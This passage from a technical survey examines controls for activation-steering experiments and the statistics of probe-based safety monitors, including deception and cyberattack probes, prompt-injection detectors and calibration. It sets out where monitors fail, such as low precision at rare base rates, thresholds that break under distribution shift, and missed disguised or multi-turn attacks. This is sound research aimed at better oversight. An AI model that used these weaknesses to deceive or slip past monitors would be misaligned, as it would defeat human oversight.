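Even so, such a change does not show that the model normally uses the direction, because steering can push activations to places they never reach on their own. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), the steering vectors were much larger than the changes that occur naturally in the models' activations. A steering effect also does not show whether the direction represents the concept it is named after, or whether many other directions would have had the same effect. Most controls are designed to test these two things.

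### Average effects and reversals

Suppose a test question has one answer that shows the target behaviour, $y^+$, and one that does not, $y^-$. A model computes a number called a logit for every possible next token before converting these numbers into probabilities. The effect of steering on question $x$ is the change in the difference between the two answers' logits:

$$\Delta m(x) = \big[\text{logit}(y^+) - \text{logit}(y^-)\big]_{\text{steered}} - \big[\text{logit}(y^+) - \text{logit}(y^-)\big]_{\text{unsteered}}$$

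An effect of 1 multiplies the odds of the target answer over the other one by 2.7. The mean effect is the average of $\Delta m$ over the test questions, and the reversed share is the fraction of questions for which $\Delta m$ is negative. For example, effects of +4, +1 and −2 have a mean of +1, even though steering lowered the odds of the target answer on one of the three questions. A vector with no systematic effect would lower those odds on about half of the test questions.

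*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested difference-of-means vectors in Llama-2-7B-chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour, such as preferring small immediate rewards to larger later ones. The researchers built each vector from 250 examples and tested it on 500 other questions. The average effect across datasets was positive, but about a third of the effects on individual questions were negative. The share of negative effects ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets.

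The mean effect can have a tiny p-value even when many individual effects are reversed. If the effects in a dataset are normally distributed and a third of them are negative, their mean is only 0.43 standard deviations above zero. With 500 questions, that mean is nearly ten standard errors above zero. The reversals are not sampling noise, because the model computes essentially the same logits each time it sees the same prompt. Some reversals may be very small, so papers should show the whole distribution of effects next to the reversed share.

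Braun and colleagues also built the vectors from seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included the answer, an instruction or worked examples. No type was clearly best, and their average effects were similar. But vectors from different types had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, so two almost perpendicular vectors could steer about equally well. A shortage of data does not explain these differences, because with 200 or more examples, vectors from different samples of the same prompt type had a similarity above 0.99.

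*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis that extends this work on the same model and datasets, examines whether the seven prompt types succeed on the same datasets and questions. Their reversed shares ranged from 29% to 43%. Across datasets, the effects of many pairs of prompt types correlated above 0.8, so a behaviour that is easy to steer with one type is usually easy to steer with another. Across individual questions, the correlations were much more mixed and some were negative, so two vectors can have the same average effect while improving the results on different questions.

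### Does better separation mean better steering?

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict how well a vector steers. One is directional agreement, the average cosine between the vector and the individual differences used to compute it. The other is d′, the standardised distance between the two classes, measured along the vector. Datasets with higher values had larger steering effects and fewer reversals. They found the same pattern for separation along directions from two trained classifiers. One weakness of this check is that each classifier was fitted to 1,000 activations of 4,096 entries each and scored on the same activations, which almost guarantees good separation.

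Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no such relation. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, punctuation habits and impersonating Marie Curie, and had GPT-4.1 score how strongly each answer showed the behaviour. The correlation between separation and this score was −0.045 (p = 0.756). With 50 behaviours, the 95% interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, which rules out a strong positive relation between these two measures.

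The results may differ because the two studies measured different kinds of separation. Along a difference-of-means vector, the distance between the class means is the vector's length, and d′ divides that distance by the spread within the classes. If two behaviours both have vectors of length 4 but have spreads of 1 and 4, their d′ values are 4 and 1. Raw distance could then fail to predict steering even though d′ succeeds.

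Braun's data suggest that this is not the main reason. In the more steerable datasets, the individual differences were longer and agreed more in direction, so their average must also have been longer. Raw distance would therefore have predicted steerability there too. Part of Braun's result may come from raw distance alone, because the experiments added each vector at its full length, and a longer vector changes the activations more. This objection applies less to reversals, because a longer vector makes every effect larger without changing its sign, as long as effects are roughly proportional to the vector's length.

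A more likely reason is that Bas and Novak correlated separation with the score after steering, not with the change in the score. If a model already scores 80 for agreeableness and 5 for talking like a pirate, a vector that adds 10 points to the first looks better than one that adds 60 to the second, because the final scores are 90 and 65. They also describe separation inconsistently, in one place as a difference between activations and in another as a difference between the trait scores of the texts used to build the vector, which would not measure activations. To settle the question, someone would have to compute d′ and raw distance for the same behaviours and compare both with the change from the unsteered model, at strengths that leave the text coherent.

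### Random and orthogonal vectors

Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations changes its output, so the first control is to add a random vector of the same length. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran this control in *The Confidence Manifold* for a probe that predicts whether an answer is correct. They steered Qwen2-7B along the probe's weights on 617 held-out questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The model got 56% wrong without steering, 61% when steered away from correctness, and 52% when steered towards it. The total difference was 9.1 percentage points in the intended direction, compared with −0.8 points for random directions.

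The 9.1-point swing combines the effects of steering in opposite directions, so steering toward accuracy gains only about 4 points. If the two error rates came from separate sets of questions, the 95% interval for the swing would run from about 3.6 to 14.6 points, but it is probably narrower because both rates come from the same questions. In six models, including this one, the swing ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points.

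Cho and colleagues also used an orthogonal control, which is a random vector with its component along the probe's direction removed. This control is barely stricter than an ordinary random vector, because the cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction in $d$ dimensions is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.014 for 5,000 dimensions, so there is little to remove. The orthogonal control changed the error rate by −0.3 points. It differed from the random control by about three questions out of 617, which gives an idea of how much such figures vary by chance.

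Steering along one direction also doesn't show how many dimensions the model uses for correctness. To find out, Cho and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which learns a small set of dimensions to swap between a correct and an incorrect example so that the prediction flips. In five models, it worked best with one to five dimensions. They also erased the direction, and probes could then detect correctness only at chance level. This shows only that the probes needed the direction. Cho and colleagues describe it as necessary, but they did not measure whether the model's own answers got worse without it.

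Vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, because later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. A fairer comparison therefore adjusts the strength of each vector until all of them have the same side effect on unrelated text. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the probabilities of the next token $t$ without steering, $p_0$, and with it, $p_v$, averaged over a set $N$ of neutral texts:

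$$K = \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{x \in N} \sum_t p_0(t \mid x)\, \ln \frac{p_0(t \mid x)}{p_v(t \mid x)}$$

$K$ is zero if steering changes nothing on these texts. Matching it does not guarantee that the vectors disturb the task itself equally.

### Why five random vectors are too few

Random vectors give a Monte Carlo p-value in the same way as the random networks earlier. If a researcher tries five random vectors and the real vector has a larger effect than all of them, p = (1 + 0)/(5 + 1), or about 0.17. With only five random vectors, p cannot reach 0.05, however large the real effect is. That takes at least 19 random vectors, and more if the researcher tests several behaviours and corrects for multiple comparisons.

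Testing more questions does not help, because it makes the effect of each vector more precise without showing how much random vectors differ from one another. A researcher could instead assume that the effects of random vectors are normally distributed. Five random vectors would then be enough for a one-sided test at the 5% level if the real vector's effect is about 2.3 of their standard deviations above their mean. But five values are too few to check that assumption, and trying 20 vectors usually takes little extra compute.

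### Vectors built the same way

Beating random vectors is a low bar, because they ignore the structure of the activations. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, compared one vector with three kinds of control, all matched on KL divergence. The vector was supposed to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users who are wrong, and had a mean effect of 4.23 on 128 questions. The first kind of control was a random vector. The second was a random combination of the eight directions along which activations vary most. For the third, Luo and colleagues rebuilt the vector from the same pairs of prompts but reversed each pair's difference with probability one half:

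| Control | Effect that 5% of the controls exceed | Controls that reach the real effect | Controls with a cosine above 0.5 to the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 8% |
| Randomly reversed pairs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25% |

Random vectors had an average effect of 1.12, about a quarter of the real vector's effect. In Cho and colleagues' experiment, random vectors had almost no effect, perhaps because they matched the real vector only in length. An average above zero also suggests that disruption alone favours the target answer here. If a model is strongly biased towards agreeing with the user, almost anything that weakens its biases will appear to reduce sycophancy.

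For the randomly reversed pairs, p = 5/321, or 0.016. Luo and colleagues had committed to a threshold of 0.01 after Holm's correction, so the vector failed this comparison. All four controls that reached the real effect had a cosine above 0.80 to the real vector, however, so they were close to being copies of it. The algebra shows how copies arise. Let $d_i$ be the difference for pair $i$, $\bar d$ the average difference, $\epsilon_i = \pm 1$ the random signs and $\bar\epsilon$ their average. The control vector is then

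$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \epsilon_i d_i = \bar\epsilon\,\bar d + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \epsilon_i\,(d_i - \bar d)$$

The first term is the real vector times a random number. That number shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, but so does the second term, so after rescaling to a standard length the share of the real vector remains, however many pairs there are. Luo and colleagues give an approximation for the standard deviation of the cosine between control and real vector:

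$$A = \frac{\text{rms}(d_i \cdot u)}{\text{rms}(\|d_i\|)}$$

Here $u$ is the real vector scaled to length 1, and rms is the root mean square over the pairs. In this experiment $A$ was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation was 0.58. When all pairs agree perfectly, $A$ is 1 and every control is either the real vector or its opposite. The control is therefore least informative for vectors with high directional agreement, which Braun and colleagues found steer best. Noël's meaningless directions for evaluation awareness were made by the same kind of random reversal, so the baseline from them may be somewhat too high.

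Reversing exactly half of the pairs makes $\bar\epsilon$ zero and removes the first term. Luo and colleagues did this in later experiments, reversing eight of every 16 pairs. A vector for switching from English to French passed all their tests in both models they tried, and one for making text less toxic passed in DeepSeek-V2-Lite but not in Qwen3-14B. These results show that a vector can pass the tests, which matters for interpreting the failure of the anti-sycophancy vector.

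That vector also failed a test of its worst cases. The seventh-lowest of its 128 effects was −1.5, and many control vectors had an equal or higher value. A vector can therefore pass a test of its mean effect but fail one of its lowest effects, which is another example of the problem of reversals.

The controls had a range of cosines to the real vector, so Luo and colleagues could see how the effect depends on direction. Vectors with a cosine of about 0.3, more than 70 degrees away from the real one, had 73% of its effect, and those with a cosine of 0.9 had 97%. The exact opposite of the vector had an effect of −3.90. So the sign of the direction matters, but even a very rough approximation of the vector keeps most of its effect. These results come from one behaviour at one layer of one model. They fit with the finding that vectors from different prompts have similar effects, though some of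 those vectors were even further apart.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* compared a vector for one task with other structured directions of the same length. In Llama, the right vector had an effect of 0.82 and the others had effects of at most 0.09. In Qwen, three of the others had effects of 0.61 to 0.67, larger than the right vector's 0.54, while a random direction had an effect of 0.18. A researcher who compared the right vector only with random directions in Qwen would have wrongly reported that the effect was specific to that vector.

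### Changed answer labels

In multiple-choice tests, a vector may push the model towards a letter instead of a meaning. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from questions about social norms in which A always meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". They then reassigned the letters in the test questions and kept the vectors fixed. If a vector towards "expected" represents the meaning, it should favour A once A means "expected". If it represents the letter, it should still favour C. The table gives the effects averaged over four models:

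| Meaning of A, B, C in the test | Effect on the original letters | Effect on the meanings |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The first row is the usual test, and it cannot distinguish the two explanations. In the other rows, the effect mostly stayed with the letters. A vector that acted only on letters, with an effect of 3, should give about −1.5 on the meanings in the second and third rows, where all three labels moved, and about 0 in the last three. Most of the measured values are higher, so a smaller part of the effect probably followed the meaning.

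The result varied between models and tasks. When Gao and colleagues also changed the order of the options and replaced the letters with X, Y, Z or 1, 2, 3, Qwen followed the meaning more than the letter. On a dataset of judgments about everyday actions, the average over models favoured the meaning under all five reassignments. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* also found that steering effects were tied to the literal labels. When the answer labels changed, the unsteered models followed the new assignment, but the steering effect did not reverse with it.

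Gao and colleagues traced the letter effect to a small part of the vector. They found the directions in activation space that most change the model's choice between letters, and split the vector into a component along those directions and a remainder. The component accounted for 15% of the vector's squared length but 96% of its effect on that choice. This suggests how almost perpendicular vectors could steer equally well in a multiple-choice test. Two vectors that share such a component but are otherwise unrelated have a cosine of about 0.15.

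They subtracted the average effect of five random vectors from every figure. This is a reasonable correction for general disturbance, but it is not a significance test against random vectors. Their narrow intervals, such as 4.59 to 4.67 for the first row, describe variation between questions. The evidence for the letter effect comes from comparing letters with meanings, which uses the same vector for both and doesn't depend on the number of random vectors.

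A steering vector's effect on multiple-choice answers may not carry over to free text. Gao and colleagues tested published vectors for three behaviours in two Llama-2 models. The refusal vector had a large effect on the choice between A and B but no detectable effect on written answers. The sycophancy vector had a negative effect on the choice (−0.48) but made written answers more sycophantic.

### Opposite cases and side effects

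A steering vector that makes a model correct users' mistakes might also make it contradict users who are right. Luo and colleagues tested this with 64 facts, each in one prompt where the user is wrong and one where the user is right. They used two models and two scoring methods. When the user was wrong, steering improved the score in all four combinations, so reporting only those prompts would have made it look successful every time. When the user was right, steering lowered the score in three of the four.

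Three people then rated freely written answers. DeepSeek-V2-Lite stated the correct fact 17 percentage points more often when the user was wrong, and did not get worse when the user was right. Qwen3-14B barely changed. In the scored tests, only Qwen3-14B had succeeded, so which model seemed to have learned to correct users depended on the measure.

Steering one behaviour can also change others. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured 67 behaviours in three models while steering about 50 of them one at a time. They generated text at five steering strengths, had another model score every behaviour from 1 to 4, and fitted a line to the scores. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviours showed a side effect, which is 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect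 was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions.

A single pattern, from terse to elaborate answers, explained about 64% of the variation in these effects. A control on one unrelated benchmark could easily miss it. For example, a maths test marked only on the final answer would not show that the model had become much more verbose.

The cosine between two steering vectors is a poor predictor of their side effects. It explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. One reason is that cosine is symmetric and side effects are not. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Vectors with a low cosine to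 the refusal direction could still change refusals, so developers who steer a deployed model have to measure its refusals directly.

### Strength and fluency

Testing a steering direction at one strength does not show how its effect changes with strength. Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20 and found that the target trait usually rose to a peak at low to moderate strength, then declined. Coherence and relevance fell steadily as strength increased. Over all trials, steered answers scored 49 out of 100 for coherence and 44 for relevance, while answers from models told to adopt the trait scored about 88 for coherence and 79 to 82 for relevance. Logit differences cannot reveal this damage, because they compare two answers even when the model would write neither. Researchers therefore need to score fluency separately at every strength they report.

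The choice of strength can also reverse a comparison. Suppose steering has the same maximum effect in two settings but takes twice the strength to reach half of it in the second, with effects of

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{\alpha^2 + 10^2} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\alpha^2}{\alpha^2 + 20^2}$$

The two settings differ only in the midpoint, the strength that produces half the maximum effect. The second effect is 29% of the first at strength 5 and 97% at strength 100, so neither ratio describes this difference.

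Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, found this problem when comparing ordinary chat with agents that use tools. Pinto steered models towards or away from refusing requests and measured the effect across a range of steering strengths in both settings. In all five cases where the comparison was possible, steering affected the agent more than the chat model at some strengths and less at others. In OLMo-2-7B, the ratio of the agent effect to the chat effect ranged from 3.9 to 0.59.

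The midpoints, the strengths needed to reach half the maximum effect, were more informative. Llama-3.1-8B's midpoint was 5.9 as an agent and 4.8 in chat. Gemma-3-12B's midpoint as an agent was only 62% of its midpoint in chat. A developer who sets the strength in chat may therefore steer an agent too weakly or too strongly, and cannot tell which from the chat data.

Incoherent output can also distort the midpoint. When Pinto steered OLMo-2-7B towards refusal, the agent's response rose almost to its maximum at strength 30, then fell to about zero at 43 because the text had broken down. The fitted curve put the agent's midpoint 20 units above the chat midpoint, but the strengths at which each response reached one half put it 3.6 units below. Pinto excluded this case, which would otherwise have been the largest increase in the study, setting aside differences in the models' units.

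### The best probe and the best steering vector

The weights of the probe that best detects a concept can be a poor steering direction, though researchers often use them as one. Suppose the first entry of an activation is $c + e$ and the second is $e$, where $c$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and $e$ is noise. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first and recovers $c$ exactly, so its direction is (1, −1). But the concept changes only the first entry, so the difference of means is (1, 0). Steering along the probe's direction would also change the second entry, which is unrelated to the concept.

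Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this directly. They compared a whole family of directions between these two extremes,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference of means, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the classes and $I$ is the identity matrix. With a small $\lambda$, the direction corrects for noise as the good probe in the example does. As $\lambda$ grows, it approaches the difference of means. They tested 14 directions for truthfulness and for sentiment in each of three models, and compared steering effects at a fixed KL divergence on neutral text.

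The best probe and the best steering vector differed in all six combinations. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. The best steering vectors were always closer to the difference of means. In a wider test over ten layers of each model, the same pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations.

How well the best probe steers compared with the difference of means depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the probe had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, it steered about as well, and a direction between the two had an effect 27% to 56% larger than the difference of means. That advantage shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for probing and steering, so much of it probably came from using different texts for the two.

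If steering with a probe's weights fails, that is weak evidence that the model ignores the concept, because steering with the difference of means might have worked. A vector that steers well may also be a poor monitor. Braun and colleagues compared different behaviours using one kind of vector, whereas Sadeghi and Becker compared different vectors for the same concept, so their results don't contradict each other. A behaviour whose classes are far apart may be easier to steer even if the direction that separates them best is the wrong one to add.

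## Error rates, base rates and calibration in safety monitoring

A probe that separates two classes well can still be a poor monitor, because the behaviour it detects is usually rare. Researchers mostly test probes on data where about half the examples are positive, but in real traffic the base rate (the share of cases that show the behaviour) may be one in thousands.

### From recall to precision

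Suppose a share $\pi$ of $N$ conversations are deceptive, and a probe has recall $R$ and false positive rate $F$. It correctly flags $N\pi R$ conversations and wrongly flags $N(1-\pi)F$. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true positives:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

If 100 of a million conversations are positive, a probe with a recall of 83% and a false positive rate of 1% correctly flags 83 of them and falsely flags 9,999 others, so its precision is 0.8%. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each flag needs 840 hours to find the 83 cases. If the probe's scores are normally distributed, these error rates correspond to an AUROC of 0.99. On a balanced test set, the same probe would have a precision of 99%.

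For half the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 12,000. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is that low takes about 36,000 independent benign conversations with no false alarms. Raising the threshold also lowers recall. If the scores stayed normally distributed that far into the tails, the probe would catch only 21 of the 100 at the threshold that gives 50% precision.

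*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) measured this effect in detectors that read an agent's record of tool calls. The same arithmetic applies to activation probes. At a 2% attack rate, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 7.6%, or 12 false alerts for every true one. Changing only the share of hard negatives (harmless sessions that resemble attacks) moved precision between 3.9% and 11.7%. In the eleven published evaluations the paper audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and no evaluation varied that share.

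### Adding a second check

A common remedy is to have a slower and more accurate classifier read only what the probe flags. Suppose this second check confirms 90% of the correct flags and 2% of the false ones. For the million conversations above, with normal scores, three thresholds give these results:

| Probe's false positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Correct after second check | False after second check | Final precision |
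|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 49,995 | 86 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1% | 83 | 9,999 | 75 | 200 | 27% |
| 0.1% | 58 | 1,000 | 52 | 20 | 72% |

In the middle row, the reviewer's time falls from 840 hours to 23. The second check can't catch anything the probe missed, which is a reason to set the probe's threshold lower than if the probe were used alone.

The second check's 2% false positive rate may be too optimistic, because benign conversations that fool the probe are harder than average and may fool the second check for the same reason. If the second check wrongly confirmed 20% of the probe's false flags, the middle row would end with 2,000 false flags and a precision of 3.6%. Developers therefore have to measure the second check's false positive rate on benign conversations that the probe has flagged, not on ordinary traffic.

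### How error costs set the threshold

Let $C_M$ be the cost of missing a true positive and $C_F$ the cost of a false flag. If a conversation is deceptive with probability $p$, leaving it alone has an expected cost of $p\,C_M$ and flagging it has one of $(1-p)\,C_F$. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false flag, it makes sense to flag any conversation with more than a 0.1% probability of being deceptive. This cutoff applies to a conversation right at the threshold, which is less suspicious than the average flagged one. In the example, 0.8% of flagged conversations are deceptive, but one that only just crosses the threshold has about a 0.1% probability of being deceptive. A false positive rate of 1% is therefore about right if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false flag. If a miss is only 100 times as bad, the best threshold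 has a false positive rate of 0.12% and a recall of 60%.

A reviewer reads a whole conversation, but a probe may score every turn or tool call in it, so the review work created by false alarms depends on the false positive rate per conversation. If each of $n$ benign steps has an independent false positive rate of $F$, the probability of at least one false alarm is $1-(1-F)^n$. For $F$ = 5% and ten steps, this is 40%. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) reports on a probe for the moment when an agent leaks information. In one group of episodes without a leak, the probe raised an alarm on only 77 of 1,407 calls, but these alarms occurred in 30 of the 51 episodes.

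### Calibration

The rule for flagging needs a probability, and a probe's score is often not a usable one. A probe is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives a probability of 30%, about 30% are positive. Researchers check this with a reliability diagram. They sort cases into bins by stated probability and plot the observed share of positives in each bin against the average stated probability. For a calibrated probe, the points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error is the average distance from it,

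$$\text{ECE} = \sum_\ell \frac{n_\ell}{n}\,\left|\bar y_\ell - \bar p_\ell\right|$$

where bin $\ell$ has $n_\ell$ of the $n$ cases, an observed share $\bar y_\ell$ and an average stated probability $\bar p_\ell$. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome $y_i$, which is 0 or 1:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

The logistic-regression probe for the 32 toy answers in the first section gives half of them a probability of 75% and the other half 25%. Both match the data exactly. The table compares it with an overconfident version and with a forecast of 50% for every answer:

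| Stated probabilities | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% and 25% | 0 | 0.188 | 0.75 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.24 | 0.245 | 0.75 |
| 50% for every answer | 0 | 0.250 | 0.50 |

The last row has no calibration error because, as *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a constant forecast equal to the base rate is perfectly calibrated, even though it is useless for detection. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) therefore uses the Brier score and cross-entropy as its main measures, and notes that the binned calibration error also depends on the choice of bins. The Brier score can still mislead when a behaviour is rare, because at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 a constant forecast scores 0.0001, which looks excellent. A probe's Brier score is therefore meaningful only when compared with that of the constant forecast.

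Recalibration fits a function from scores to probabilities on separate labelled data. Platt scaling fits $p = 1/(1+e^{-(as+b)})$ to the score $s$. Temperature scaling fixes $b$ at zero, and isotonic regression allows any increasing function. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that the offset $b$ corrects a classifier that predicts the positive class too often or too rarely. None of these methods makes the probe better at ranking. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), recalibration brought the calibration error of almost every confidence measure close to zero, even the least informative ones, and left AUROC unchanged. A low calibration error after recalibration is therefore weak evidence that a probe is good. Recalibration also worked less well in that paper when the test used different secret words from those used for fitting.

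### Correcting for a new base rate

A probe trained on balanced data gives probabilities for a world where half of all conversations are deceptive. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case is positive are the odds before seeing the score times a factor that depends only on the score. If the base rate is $\pi_0$ in training and $\pi_1$ in use, the corrected odds are

$$\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \times \frac{\pi_1/(1-\pi_1)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}$$

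If a probe calibrated on equal numbers of positives and negatives outputs 99%, the odds are 99 to 1. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the odds become 99 to 9,999, so the corrected probability is about 1%. In Platt scaling, this correction changes only the intercept $b$.

This works only if deceptive and honest conversations each look the same as in training and only their proportions have changed. It also requires an estimate of the new base rate, which a developer may not have for a behaviour that nobody has yet caught in deployment.

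### Ranking, probabilities and thresholds come apart

If deception becomes rarer and nothing else changes, the ranking and both error rates stay the same, but the stated probabilities are too high. If a new system prompt adds 3 to every score, the ranking stays the same, but the probabilities are wrong and the old threshold flags far too many conversations. A probe can also be calibrated but unable to rank conversations, as when it assigns the base rate to every one.

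Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, found the second pattern in probes that predict whether an answer to a medical question is correct. They trained the probes on textbook prose and tested them on new facts, each written as textbook prose, a patient's question, a clinical note and a casual message. On average, AUROC was only about 0.10 lower for the other three styles than for textbook prose. But for one model, the best cutoff on a scale from 0 to 1 ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style. The calibration error was 0.341 for raw scores and still 0.135 after Platt scaling, while values below 0.05 usually count as good.

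The probe in *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) predicts whether a video model has seen enough to answer a question. On an outside benchmark, its accuracy was 14% with the original threshold and 87% with one chosen on the new data. If the original threshold gave nearly every case the same answer, always giving the other answer would have scored about 86%. The original threshold clearly failed, but the 87% is not good evidence that the probe's scores still ranked the cases well.

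*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) fixes thresholds on benign data before testing them. The simplest version sets the threshold at the highest score among a set of independent benign cases. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, a developer needs 59 cases to be 95% confident that the false positive rate is at most 5%, 299 cases for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

In two of Gao's four tests, a probe combined with a text classifier kept false positives within the 5% limit its thresholds were meant to enforce. For recognising high-stakes prompts, its AUROC was 0.957, its false positive rate was 0.7% and its recall was 64%. For predicting refusals, the figures were 0.935, 2.4% and 72%.

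The third test tried to predict whether an agent would carry out instructions that an attacker had planted in a tool's output. Each case covered ten attempts at the same task, and a false alarm on any attempt counted as a false alarm for the whole case, which makes the test stricter than monitoring a single run. Gao set a threshold on 100 benign cases to allow at most 10% false alarms, but it produced false alarms in 14 of 75 new cases, or 19%. If the old and new cases came from the same distribution, the probability of this many false alarms would be 0.0017. Another probe had an AUROC of 0.922 for single attempts, but at the 5% false-alarm threshold it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instructions at least once.

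For the fourth test, Gao had only 23 independent benign cases, too few to set a threshold. Gao reports this as an abstention because a monitor that never raises an alarm trivially has a false positive rate of zero. Before looking at these results, Gao had also required a recall of at least 80% at both the 5% and 10% limits, and none of the four monitors met this requirement.

### Google's probes for Gemini

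Kramár and colleagues give the most detailed account of probes built for a real product, in their case to detect cyberattack requests. They chose each threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates on validation data. The weights were 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on benign security questions that resemble attacks.

These weights apply to error rates, so the importance they give a missed attack relative to a false flag depends on the base rate. The validation data contained only ordinary prompts and attacks, so the false-positive rate has 10 times the weight of the miss rate. If 1 prompt in 10,000 is an attack, this amounts to treating a missed attack as about 1,000 times as bad as a false flag. If 1 in 1,000 is an attack, the factor is about 100.

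Kramár and colleagues first used a weight of 1 for missed attacks, and raised it to 5 because the probes missed too many. They published both sets of results. The table shows error rates for a basic linear probe, their selected probe under both weightings, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier:

| | Linear probe | Selected probe, weight 5 | Selected probe, weight 1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
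|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Benign security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 2.0% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 10.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 39.4% | 13.5% |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 69.6% | 20.7% |

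Because the linear probe averages over all tokens, a short harmful request barely changes its score in a prompt of several hundred thousand tokens. The selected probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one. This solved the problem without long training examples, which would have made training 22 times as expensive, but disguised attacks remained a problem. With a false positive rate of 0.7% and 1 attack in 10,000 prompts, the precision on short prompts would be about 1.3%.

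The error of a probe also depends on its random starting values. Kramár and colleagues trained each design with 100 random seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation error. This reduced the weighted test error by an average of 0.008 compared with the median seed, but the median reduction was only 0.003. Changing the design had a larger effect, as the median seed had an error of 0.064 for the linear probe and 0.025 for the best design.

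Their confidence intervals measure different kinds of variation for probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For probes, the interval shows how much the test error would vary with a different set of 100 seeds, but not with a different sample of test prompts. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it covers only the sampling of test prompts. Some of the test sets seem to be small. Every published error rate on benign multi-turn conversations about security is a multiple of 1/61, so that set probably had 61 conversations. The selected probe flagged 11.5% of them, which would give a 95% interval of about 6% to 22%.

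Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade that uses the probe for clear cases and sends uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on everything. They give the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The cost saving is well established, but the reduction in error may be partly luck, because most of the intervals overlap and they chose the best operating point using the test results.

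### Deception probes on new data

In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, trained probes for strategic deception on Llama-3.3-70B. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) report in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* that the logistic-regression version reached an AUROC of 0.964 on Roleplaying, a dataset in which the model plays characters with a reason to lie. They applied the same training recipe to a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, and added probes for high-stakes situations and for sycophancy.

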